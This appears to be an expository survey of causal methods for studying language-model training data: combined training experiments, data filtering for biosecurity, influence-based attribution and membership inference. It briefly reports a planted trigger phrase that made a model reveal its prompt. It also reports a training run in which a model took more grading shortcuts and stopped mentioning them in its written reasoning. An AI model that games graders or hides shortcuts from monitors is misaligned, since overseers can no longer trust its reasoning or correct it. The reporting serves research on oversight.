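In one experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk leaked benchmark questions and their answers into the training data. Questions repeated 4 times inflated the model's accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and those repeated 144 times by 19 points. In another, replacing 0.09% of the data with synthetic maths problems made the model much better at such problems, including some that needed more steps than any it had trained on. They also planted a trigger phrase that made the model reveal its prompt. Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier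 studies that had each used their own training runs, and all five broadly reproduced the earlier results.

Combining experiments works only if they don't affect each other. Let Yᵢ^S be the outcome of experiment i in a run that includes the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if, for every i and every set T of the others,

Yᵢ^{i} has the same distribution as Yᵢ^({i} ∪ T)

This is the no-interference assumption applied to experiments instead of people. When it holds, the effect of experiment i is its outcome in the run with all ten experiments minus its outcome in the run with none.

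Before the full training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk test whether the experiments affect one another. They take a model from partway through training, train it briefly with about 1% of the data coming from a single experiment, and measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeat this for each of the other experiments, and then with the data from all of them at once. If the maths problems changed how well the model remembered leaked answers, for instance, that would show up in the results.

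The method found dependence where one would expect it. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The method found no significant dependence among the ten experiments. This is reassuring but doesn't prove independence, because a brief test could miss an interaction that builds up over a long run. The test also wasn't suitable for the experiment on whether the model could complete texts it had never seen word for word.

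Accuracy on 10,000 benchmark questions that had not leaked was 55.2% with the experiments and 55.5% without them, so the edits did little general damage. But all ten experiments took place in one training run, so they share any peculiarities of that run. Testing thousands of leaked questions gives a precise estimate of how this model responds to them, but not of how much the result would vary if Bordt and Pawelczyk trained the model again. They recommend the approach for outcomes that respond strongly to small edits, and caution against combining experiments that target similar behaviour.

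### From small models to large ones

Before choosing training data for a large model, developers usually test the options on smaller ones. Applying the results to the large model is a transport problem that reweighting can't solve, because a larger model may respond differently to the same data.

Developers therefore tend to assume only that the better of two datasets for a small model is also better for a large one. For datasets t and t′,

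E[Y_small(t)] > E[Y_small(t′)] implies E[Y_large(t)] > E[Y_large(t′)]

Small models can show which training data is best for a larger model even if the effects differ in size, as long as the ranking stays the same. *DataDecide* (2025) tested how well this works by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text. The results varied by task. Predicting which collection would be best for the largest model took much less computing for MMLU and ARC than for HellaSwag, a test of completing passages sensibly. For SocialIQA, which has questions about social situations, small models of every size were poor guides. The largest model in the study was itself very small by commercial standards.

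Bordt and Pawelczyk's maths experiment shows how the assumption can fail. They repeated their training run with models of several sizes, and only those with at least 546 million parameters learned to solve the problems. A developer who tested the maths data on the 179-million-parameter model would have seen no benefit and might have left the data out.

In *CausalMix*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the mixture of fine-tuning data as a treatment. They fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters 512 times, each time with random proportions of coding, maths, general knowledge, instruction following and safety examples. For each run they also measured the difficulty, complexity and writing quality of the pool they drew the examples from. They then estimated how the effect of each proportion depends on the pool, and used these estimates to choose a mixture for a model with 7 billion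 parameters.

Tang and colleagues chose the proportions at random, without regard to the pool, so the pool's quality was not a confounder, although they say that their method removes this confounding. The method adds the ability to recommend different mixtures for different pools.

When trained on the mixture chosen by one version of the method, the 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 62.3 on the kinds of task used to choose the mixture, compared with 60.0 when trained on equal proportions. On tasks not used to choose it, the model scored 48.0 with the chosen mixture and 49.6 with equal proportions. The results of the small runs may therefore have carried over better to a larger model than to different tasks.

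The ranking of the methods also changed with model size. In the small model, a simpler method that did not account for the pool scored 33.3, ahead of this version of CausalMix at 32.8. In the large model, CausalMix was ahead by 62.3 to 61.3. Gaps this small may be due to chance, which makes it hard to choose between mixtures.

The choice of outcome can matter as much as the size of the model. Gao and colleagues put each document's web address in front of its text for the first 90% of training. A model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary one trained on 240 billion, but it was worse at predicting new text. Developers often use such prediction as a measure of progress that takes little compute, and on that measure the ordinary model would have looked better. The benefit seemed greater in models with at least a billion parameters, but the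 largest model also had half as much data and a lower learning rate, and there was only one run at each size.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Extrapolation has higher stakes when training data is edited for safety. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a developer could keep a model from learning facts relevant to biological weapons by filtering them out of its training data. Filtering matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can retrain them to undo safeguards added later.

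O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, which cut 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the targeted topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted further training meant to supply the missing knowledge, using up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

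All the models were trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models were trained on some of the remaining documents more than once. The treatment therefore combined removing some text with repeating other text. The repetition probably matters little for such a large effect, but it would matter more for a claim that filtering slightly improves or harms general ability.

The result may not carry over to much larger models, which might be able to infer more from the harmless biology that remains in the training data. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. The experiment identifies the effect of filtering on what a model learns in training, but a model that hasn't learned the dangerous information can still be dangerous if people use it with a search engine.

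### When the edit changes the measurement

All these experiments assume that the measure of behaviour means the same thing in both runs. In October 2026 Google reported a case where it did not. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in how a program grades the model's work. During one small training run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

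The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working.

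If the 26% rise is a rise in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model disclosed about 89 and left 11 undisclosed. By the end there were 126, of which it disclosed about 80 and left 46 undisclosed. The number of disclosed shortcuts would therefore have fallen by about 10% while the total rose by 26%.

These are before-and-after figures from a single run, and models may take more shortcuts as training goes on even without a penalty on their reasoning. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, Google found that discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. It is less clear that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, because the passage doesn't include the number of shortcuts the model took in the second run.

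A developer can guard against this by measuring an outcome that the training change doesn't directly target. Google could detect the silent shortcuts because it checked the model's solutions as well as its reasoning.

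## Estimating the effect of training examples without retraining

Retraining can test an edit that a developer already has in mind, but it can't be used to find which of millions of documents caused a behaviour, because that would take at least one training run per document. Training data attribution replaces those runs with a calculation that scores how much each training example contributed to a given output of the finished model.

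Most methods aim at the leave-one-out effect. Let θ̂ be the parameters of a model trained on all the data, and θ̂₋z those of a model trained without example z. The effect of removing z on a query q is

L(q, θ̂₋z) − L(q, θ̂)

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the output in question. A positive value means the model does worse on the query without z, so z was helping.

### A formula for leaving one example out

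Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated this difference from the finished model alone, using a tool from robust statistics. Instead of removing z, they consider a slight change in its weight. Training minimises R(θ), the average loss over n examples. At the minimum its gradient ∇R, which gives the slope of the loss in each direction, is zero. Giving z a little extra weight ε moves the minimum to a new point θ_ε, where

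∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

For small ε, the first term is roughly H(θ_ε − θ̂). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves. Solving for the change in parameters gives θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so the loss on the query changes by about

(1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient on the right measures how the loss on z changes with the parameters, and it tends to be large if the model fits z badly. The inverse Hessian converts that gradient into a shift in the parameters, which is larger in directions where moving them raises the loss on the rest of the data only slightly. The gradient on the left converts the shift into a change in the query's loss.

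For example, a model with one parameter might summarise the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 10 by a single number, with half the squared error as its loss. The best value is the mean, 4. The gradient for the measurement 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing this measurement will change the parameter by −6/4, to 2.5. The true value is 2, the mean of the remaining three. The formula underestimates the change because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, which still includes the removed measurement. With 1,000 measurements, it would give 99.9% of the true change.

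### What neural networks do to the assumptions

The derivation needs a true minimum, an invertible Hessian and a small change. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched retraining for logistic regression, a simple classifier that meets these conditions. Neural networks generally don't meet them. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Many settings of the parameters can fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that the parameters then have no unique response to a change in the training examples' weights. The change also may not be small if a developer wants to remove thousands of documents.

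Researchers usually make H invertible by adding a constant to its diagonal, a step called damping. They also have to approximate H, because it would have about 16 quadrillion entries for a model with 125 million parameters. Two common approximations are EK-FAC, which breaks H into smaller pieces layer by layer, and TRAK, which compresses the gradients with random projections.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the difference between influence scores and the results of retraining into five parts, three of which accounted for most of it. First, retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the formula describes movement away from the current ones. Second, damping keeps the parameters close to their current values. Third, if the original training stopped early, some of the change in a retrained model comes from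 extra training rather than from removing the example. The other two errors, from treating the change as linear and from solving the equations approximately, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict fairly accurately what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to do worse on a training example z, with a penalty for changing its parameters or its other predictions. In causal terms, this adjustment is a different treatment from never having trained on z, but the predictions can still help to find mislabelled examples.

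### Scoring the scores

Another approach starts from retraining experiments. *Datamodels* (2022) describes training many image classifiers on random subsets of the data, then fitting a linear function that predicts a model's output from the examples in its subset. The weight on each example is its score. This is a randomised trial with thousands of treatments at once, since chance decides which examples each model gets. On new subsets, the predictions matched the average output of 100 retrained models almost perfectly. The drawback is that the method requires training many models before it produces any scores.

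The linear datamodeling score uses the same idea to test attribution methods that need less computation. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, retrain the model on each, and record its output for a query. The score is the rank correlation between these outputs and the ones the attribution method predicted. A score of 1 means that the method put the subsets in the right order, but the predicted effects may still be the wrong size.

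Low scores are partly the fault of the test. The noise between repeat runs weakens the correlation. If λ is the variance due to noise divided by the variance between subsets, and researchers average R runs per subset, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, estimated λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for the language model GPT-2. With five runs per subset, a common choice, a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.77 on the classifier and 0.96 on GPT-2. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves similarly. Two runs per subset are enough to estimate λ and correct for it.

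### Differentiating through training

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate the effect of a small change in a training example's weight without assuming that training reached a minimum. They treat training as a chain of updates, each of which depends on the weights of the examples in that batch. They then work backwards from the final output, adding up how much a slight change in each example's weight at each step would have altered that output.

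Ilyas and Engstrom dropped a random 1% of the training images for a small classifier and found that MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the true outputs, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For an instruction-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. The comparison somewhat favors MAGIC because the starting parameters and data order were held fixed. The task was therefore to predict how one particular run would respond, whereas the existing methods are designed to predict the average over runs.

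MAGIC became less accurate as the share of data removed rose to 20%, because it still extrapolates in a straight line from the full dataset. It also requires a training procedure in which small changes in weights have smoothly varying effects, so standard procedures sometimes need modifying. Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, which is practical for one puzzling answer but not for thousands. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the compute needed by using one backward pass to measure a weighted mix of many queries, then estimating each query's scores from a limited number of mixes.

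### Two copies of the same document

Even a perfect leave-one-out calculation can miss a cause. Suppose two websites carry the same article, which is the only source of some fact, and one copy is enough for the model to learn the fact. Removing either copy alone would not stop the model from learning it, so the calculation would find that neither copy had an effect on whether the model learned the fact, even though removing both would prevent it.

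| Copies in the training data | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 90% |
| A only | 90% |
| B only | 90% |
| Neither | 10% |

Removing only A or only B changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Removing both causes a drop of 80 percentage points. An analyst who added up the single-document effects would conclude that the article had no effect on the answer.

Random subsets can reveal the cause if they are small enough. A adds 80 points when B is absent and nothing when B is present. If each copy has an independent 50% chance of being in a subset, A's average effect is therefore 40 points. B's is the same, and the two correctly add up to 80. But if subsets leave out only 1% of the data, B is absent from about 1% of them, so A's average effect is only 0.8 points. Both copies are absent from only about one subset in 10,000. A method could therefore do extremely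 well on tests like the 1% deletions used for MAGIC and still fail to detect the article's effect.

Approximate methods may make the opposite mistake and give every copy a high score, because near-identical documents have near-identical gradients. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that adding up such scores counts the same information repeatedly. They choose examples one at a time, according to how much each reduces the remaining uncertainty about the query, so a second copy adds little once the first is in the set. This gives a more varied list of sources, but someone who wanted to delete the fact would still have to remove the second copy too.

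### A test with a known source

In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested whether influence functions find documents that a model demonstrably learned from. They choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and train one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus with every sentence containing that property removed. They keep only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong. Then they check whether the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores contain the property.

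They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and tested them on four grammatical constructions and a set of facts about the world. Of the three methods they compared, GradSim ignores the Hessian, while TrackStar and K-FAC approximate it in different ways. To isolate the property being tested, they scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", minus its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself".

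For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten training examples had the same construction. The best figure was 51% both for questions such as "Which girls ran?" and for words like "anymore" that depend on a negative. It was 30% for reflexives like "himself". For facts, the best figure was 35% in one corpus and 26% in another. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was the weakest overall.

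Sindlinger and colleagues also tested BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, without using the model. It found reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on everything else. The test's design partly explains its worse result on facts. If the two test sentences are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", subtracting the second from the first leaves BM25 searching for only "France". It did much better when given only the correct sentence.

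A sentence that lacks the property may still be a correct answer. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it might help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia corpus, 66% of K-FAC's top ten results mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19% mentioned both. This is compatible with the retraining experiments by Nadkarni and colleagues, in which models retained many facts after losing the documents that mentioned both names.

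This test of where a model's knowledge came from is weaker for facts than for grammar. On Wikipedia, the filtered model lost 261 facts that the full model knew, but its accuracy on 3,221 facts fell by only 3.2 points, which implies that it gained about 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the filtering, which also removed competing wrong answers. Each model was trained only once, so chance may explain some of the losses and gains.

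### Why the benchmarks disagree

BM25 has done better than influence methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, argue that nobody could explain this because the benchmarks differed in corpus, queries and task at once. They fine-tuned a language model on fictitious facts, which it could have learned only from known documents, and varied one feature of the data at a time.

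TRAK and EK-FAC did much worse when many documents stated the same fact. When only one document stated each fact, TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of them appeared in its top 50. The equivalent figure for EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding decoys, irrelevant documents that imitated the query's wording, reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing. The number of facts mattered less. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the made-up facts. TRAK will therefore look better than it is on a benchmark with one document per fact and no decoys, but useless on one with many documents per fact.

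Yu and colleagues trace the failures to the way these methods score a document. The evidence is often in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole text dilutes it. The usual loss also multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 99% keeps only 1% of its gradient, even if it states the fact. Dropping this factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

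This improvement may make the scores less accurate as estimates of the effect of removing one document. The factor 1 − p is part of the gradient that training uses, and when 50 documents contain the same fact, removing one probably does change very little. A method that finds all 50 is good at locating sources, but that is a different task from estimating the effect of a single removal. Yu and colleagues checked their scores against retraining, but they removed many documents together. On an existing benchmark of real facts, removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8% with the factor and by 40% without it.

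### Deleting, repeating or rewriting the examples

Developers who use these scores mostly want to change a model's behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this use in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. In four open models, they scored fine-tuning examples for their influence on whether the model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They took the 2.5% of examples predicted to help most and the 2.5% predicted to harm most, and retrained after deleting each set, doubling its weight, or rewriting its responses. For comparison, they did the same with random examples.

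Deleting or doubling the examples had weak effects that varied between models and sometimes went in the opposite direction to the one intended. Rewriting the responses had strong effects in the intended direction, stronger than those of rewriting random examples. A test on refusing harmful requests had similar results. The table shows one model's safety scores on the HarmBench benchmark, where a higher score is safer. The model scored 0.841 without any intervention.

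| Change to the examples | Predicted to help refusal | Predicted to harm refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

If the influence scores were right, deleting the helpful examples would make the model less safe and deleting the harmful ones would make it safer, but the two deletions had the same result. Doubling the examples' weights moved safety in the opposite direction from the prediction both times, although differences this small may be noise. Rewriting examples had a large effect, and the effect was larger for the selected examples than for random ones. On another set of harmful requests, however, rewriting random examples did nearly as much damage as rewriting the helpful ones.

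Luo and colleagues say that rewriting examples does not test the influence formula, which concerns an example's weight, not its content. Engels and Nanda similarly found that new responses removed traits that deletion had left in place. The result from Luo and colleagues shows that influence scores can locate examples that a developer can rewrite to change a behaviour, but not that those examples originally produced it.

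### Does one document have an effect at all?

Some researchers doubt that the leave-one-out effect is a meaningful quantity to estimate for a neural network. If repeated training runs on identical data produce models that differ by far more than removing one document could cause, it is hard to say what a particular model would have done without that document.

The effect of a training example can be defined as an average over runs, as with any other training intervention, but that average is often impossible to measure. If removing a document shifts an output by a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, a researcher would need roughly 160,000 runs with the document and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. Using the same random choices in both conditions can help. *LoRIF* (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model on the full data and with each of 50 randomly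 chosen examples removed in turn, using the same 50 sets of random choices each time, for 2,550 runs in all. Scores from LoGRA, an approximate influence method, had a correlation of 0.36 with the measured effects. That correlation is modest, but it would have been about zero if single examples had no systematic effect.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the whole distribution of possible models as the outcome, so an example can matter even if removing it doesn't change the average. They predicted that removing certain images of handwritten digits would barely change the mean of an output but would substantially change its variance, and retraining confirmed this. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate effects on this distribution even when the loss has no single minimum. This helps to explain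 why influence functions work in networks that violate the assumptions of their original derivation. Effects are easier to detect when more examples are removed. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) reports that, across repeated retraining of an image generator, deleting the highest-scoring images changed the distribution of finished models more than deleting the same number at random.

Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the random choices made in training. They ask how one particular model would have differed if only its training data had changed. In Pearl's hierarchy this is a counterfactual question, whereas a question about the average over training runs is an interventional one. The answer for one model may not hold for the next training run, so it is more useful for investigating an incident than for choosing data.

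The objection therefore shows only that a document has no fixed effect on "the" output that holds whatever happens in training. Researchers can still define its effect on an average or a distribution, as long as they specify which one is the estimand. These effects are harder to define if the model influences its own later training data, as a recommender does. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that an example's effect then includes its effect on the data the system collects afterwards, which a calculation from a fixed dataset leaves out.

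### Suspects and royalties

Attribution is most defensible as a way of choosing what to test. A developer looking for the source of a behaviour can take the few hundred highest-scoring documents, add any near-copies, rewrite or remove them as a group, and retrain. If the scores are poor, the experiment will show little effect and the developer will have wasted some computing. BM25's top results are worth including too, since they take almost no compute to find and sometimes beat the alternatives.

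Paying people for their data requires more accurate scores than other uses do, because errors in the scores become errors in payments and no later experiment catches them. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of unfair compensation for this reason. One improvement is to estimate effects for whole groups of examples. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well an image generator would account for a picture if it had not been trained on a given artistic style. It approximates that model by making the trained one unlearn the style, which was about 100 times faster than retraining in one test. But if two groups contain the same material, removing either one alone may still change nothing.

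Better estimates would not settle how to divide the money. In the example of the two websites, payments based on leave-one-out effects would give both owners nothing for an article worth 80 points. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what each document adds over every order in which the documents could arrive, and it credits each owner with 40 points. If the owner of B then posts a second copy, each of the three copies gets 26.7 points, and that owner's total rises to 53.3.

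## Measuring memorisation in a finished model

Dividing royalties for training data requires knowing which documents a developer used, but the leading developers rarely publish a list. A newspaper that suspects a company of training on its articles can usually only query the finished model and look for traces of them.

Researchers call such a trace memorisation and define it as a causal effect. The treatment is the inclusion of a text in the training data, and the outcome is the model's score for that same text, usually based on the probability it assigns to the text. If Y(1) is the score after training with the text and Y(0) is the score after training without it, memorisation is Y(1) − Y(0). This is the leave-one-out effect with the training example as its own query. A high score alone doesn't show memorisation, because any language model will give a high probability to a list of the months,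 whether or not that particular copy was in its training data.

A membership test predicts that a text is a "member" of the training data if the text's score is above some threshold. Researchers often summarise such a test by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Even, Berenfeld and colleagues note in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) that data protection authorities recommend tests of this kind for assessing whether a model leaks personal information. Lawsuits such as the New York Times's against OpenAI raise the related question of whether a developer used particular texts. If a model was trained on an article but retains no detectable trace of it, a privacy regulator may be satisfied while the newspaper still has a complaint.

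### Many runs, one run or none

Even and colleagues distinguish three ways to measure how well a membership test works, according to how many times the evaluator trains a model.

With many runs, the evaluator picks a text, tosses a coin to decide whether to include it, trains a model and records the score, then repeats all this with another text. This is a randomised trial, so the difference in average scores between included and excluded texts estimates average memorisation. It can take hundreds or thousands of training runs. A common variant trains each model on a random subset S of the data, so that every run provides evidence about every text. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) gives the estimand for a text x as

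E[score of x | x in S] − E[score of x | x not in S]

Few researchers can do enough training runs to estimate this well for each text. *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models trained on random halves of the data gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) could hold out each example only five times. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) trained many reference models with up to a billion parameters. Its tests detected membership, but their AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

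With one training run, the evaluator tosses a coin for each of n texts and trains the model on those that come up heads. This saves a great deal of computing but allows interference between texts, as it does between experiments when Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten into one run. If two websites carry the same article and only one copy comes up heads, the model will also predict the excluded copy well, so inclusion seems to make little difference.

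Even and colleagues therefore define Y_i(a) as the score of text i when its own inclusion is set to a and chance decides the rest. Randomisation still identifies the average of Y_i(1) − Y_i(0), but all n scores come from the same model, so their errors may not average out. They do average out if training is stable, meaning that no single text has much influence on how the model treats the others. Let α be the most that swapping one training text can change the expected loss on a new text, and β the most it can change the loss on any other training text. For scores between 0 and 1 that come from the model's loss, the error is with high probability of the order of

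1/√n + α√n + β√n

The first term is ordinary sampling error. The other two vanish only if α and β shrink faster than 1/√n. For some simple models, α is about 1/N, where N is the total number of training texts. With 10,000 randomised texts among a million, the second term is then about 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for sampling error.

The guarantee is weaker for large language models. Even and colleagues show that β is small when a model fits its training data almost perfectly, but language models are typically trained for about one pass through their data and don't fit it that closely. Near-copies also make the condition less likely to hold, because swapping one may noticeably change the loss on the other.

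Researchers can sometimes use randomisation that a developer has already done. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) treats the random division of a public dataset into training and test documents as a trial, to test whether giving Wikipedia articles extra weight in training made Pythia, a family of open models, memorise them more. The differences were small compared with the natural variation between documents. The New York Times has alleged that OpenAI gave the newspaper's articles extra weight, and this result suggests that doing so need not make a model memorise them much more.

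### Old articles and new ones

Without doing any training runs, the evaluator compares a finished model's behaviour on texts known to be in its training data with its behaviour on texts known not to be. The second group is usually made up of texts that appeared after the training data's cutoff date. Nobody randomised which texts went into training, so this is an observational study, with confounding as well as interference.

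In the invented figures below, training on an article reduces the model's loss on it by 0.1.

| | Older topics | Newer topics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of articles from before the cutoff | 90% | 10% |
| Share of articles from after the cutoff | 30% | 70% |
| Loss if the model trained on the article | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Loss if it did not | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The model trained on all the articles from before the cutoff, so their average loss is 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 2.0. The average loss for articles from after the cutoff is 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 3.0 = 2.7. The gap of 0.7 is seven times the true effect of 0.1. A model that had memorised nothing would still show a gap of 0.6, because most of the later articles cover subjects that are harder to predict.

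Published tests have had this problem. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built classifiers that examine only the texts, without querying the model. These outperformed the best published membership test on all eight datasets they studied. In one dataset, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages about events after 2022. When 5% of non-members were wrongly labelled as members, a classifier using only word counts identified 94.7% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best membership test.

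Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. Das and colleagues compared research papers posted in February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February papers to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a label that authors used for a conference with a March deadline. On this dataset, the blind classifier did only slightly better than the membership test. It identified 2.7% of members and the test identified 2.5%, when each wrongly labelled 1% of non-members as members.

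A blind classifier's success doesn't prove that a membership test relies on the same clues. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) provides more direct evidence from a placebo test, which compared Wikipedia text that the Pythia models had never trained on with Wikipedia text from after 2023. Membership tests separated the two sets, so they were detecting the period the text came from rather than whether the models had trained on it.

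### Correcting for the difference

Even and colleagues replace the usual measures with causal ones, all defined for the population that the members come from.

| Usual measure | Causal measure |
|---|---|
| Average score of members minus that of non-members | E[Y(1) − Y(0)] |
| Share of members scoring above t | P(Y(1) > t) |
| Share of non-members scoring above t | P(Y(0) > t) |
| AUC calculated from the two shares | AUC calculated from the two causal shares |

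The two columns agree if inclusion was random. Otherwise the evaluator has to reweight the non-members to estimate what the members' loss would have been if the model hadn't trained on them. The evaluator trains a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a text with features x is a member, and gives each non-member the weight π(x)/(1 − π(x)). With equal numbers of articles from before and after the cutoff, 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75% of those on older topics are members, so each non-member on those topics gets a weight of 3. Non-members on newer topics get a weight of 1/7. The non-members' weighted average loss is 3 × 0.3 × 2.0 + (1/7) × 0.7 × 3.0 = 2.1, and subtracting the members' 2.0 gives the true effect, 0.1.

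The correction requires overlap, meaning that every kind of member must also occur among the non-members. Whether it does depends on which features the classifier uses. If the features include dates, no article from before the cutoff has a counterpart after it. If they include only common words, there is plenty of overlap, but differences that the words don't capture remain confounders. For example, other documents in the training data may discuss or quote an older article. The model would then predict that article better than a similar new one, even if it had never trained on the article itself.

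Even and colleagues tested the correction where they could also find non-members from the same population as the members. The table gives the AUC of a membership test in each case.

| Model | Comparable non-members | Shifted non-members, uncorrected | Shifted non-members, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on simulated data | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Image classifier | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned language model | about 0.6 | above 0.95 | about 0.6 |

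In the simulation, weights based on the true probabilities brought the AUC back to 0.56. Estimated weights removed only about two thirds of the error, and the estimate of average memorisation was still about 70% too high.

The language model was a small Pythia model fine-tuned on half the titles of press statements from the Biden White House. The other half served as comparable non-members, and titles from the second Trump administration served as non-members from a different distribution. Without the correction, an evaluator would have concluded that the model had memorised its training data almost completely, even though the test was mostly detecting differences between the two administrations' titles.

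They also applied the correction to a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, using six collections of text. It removed most of the apparent memorisation of research papers, medical articles and computer code, where members and non-members differed greatly. It made less difference for Wikipedia, web pages and a technology forum. This evidence is weaker because there was no benchmark for the corrected figures. The code collection had only 268 non-members, and a fifth of the data was left for the final evaluation.

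### When the groups barely overlap

Later work focuses on how much an evaluator can still conclude when old and new texts have little in common. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, calculates a lower bound on leakage instead of an estimate. It expresses leakage as a number μ, where deciding whether a text was in the training data is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart.

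In one test they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 for many passes over the same text, with machine-written passages as non-members. The corrected bound rose from about 0.2 after 37 passes to about 0.7 after 150, as expected if the model was memorising more of its data. Without the correction, the figures were 0.73 and 1.86. They also examined an earlier study's comparison of emails from the company Enron with a collection of spam. A classifier could separate the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.98, and the corrected bound fell to zero, so this comparison can't establish whether the model leaked anything.

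Cebere and colleagues also found a problem that reweighting doesn't address. Consecutive frames in a dataset of wildlife photographs show the same animal. If one frame is in the training data and the next serves as a non-member, the model will treat them alike, so an audit may find no memorisation even if the model has memorised a great deal.

*Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) found that the corrections from Cebere and colleagues often gave bounds near zero when the shift was large. Its alternative method uses the non-members to learn how the score depends on a text's content, then predicts what members would have scored if the model had not been trained on them. The method subtracts an allowance for extrapolation error, estimated by making similar predictions within the non-members and comparing them with the actual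 scores.

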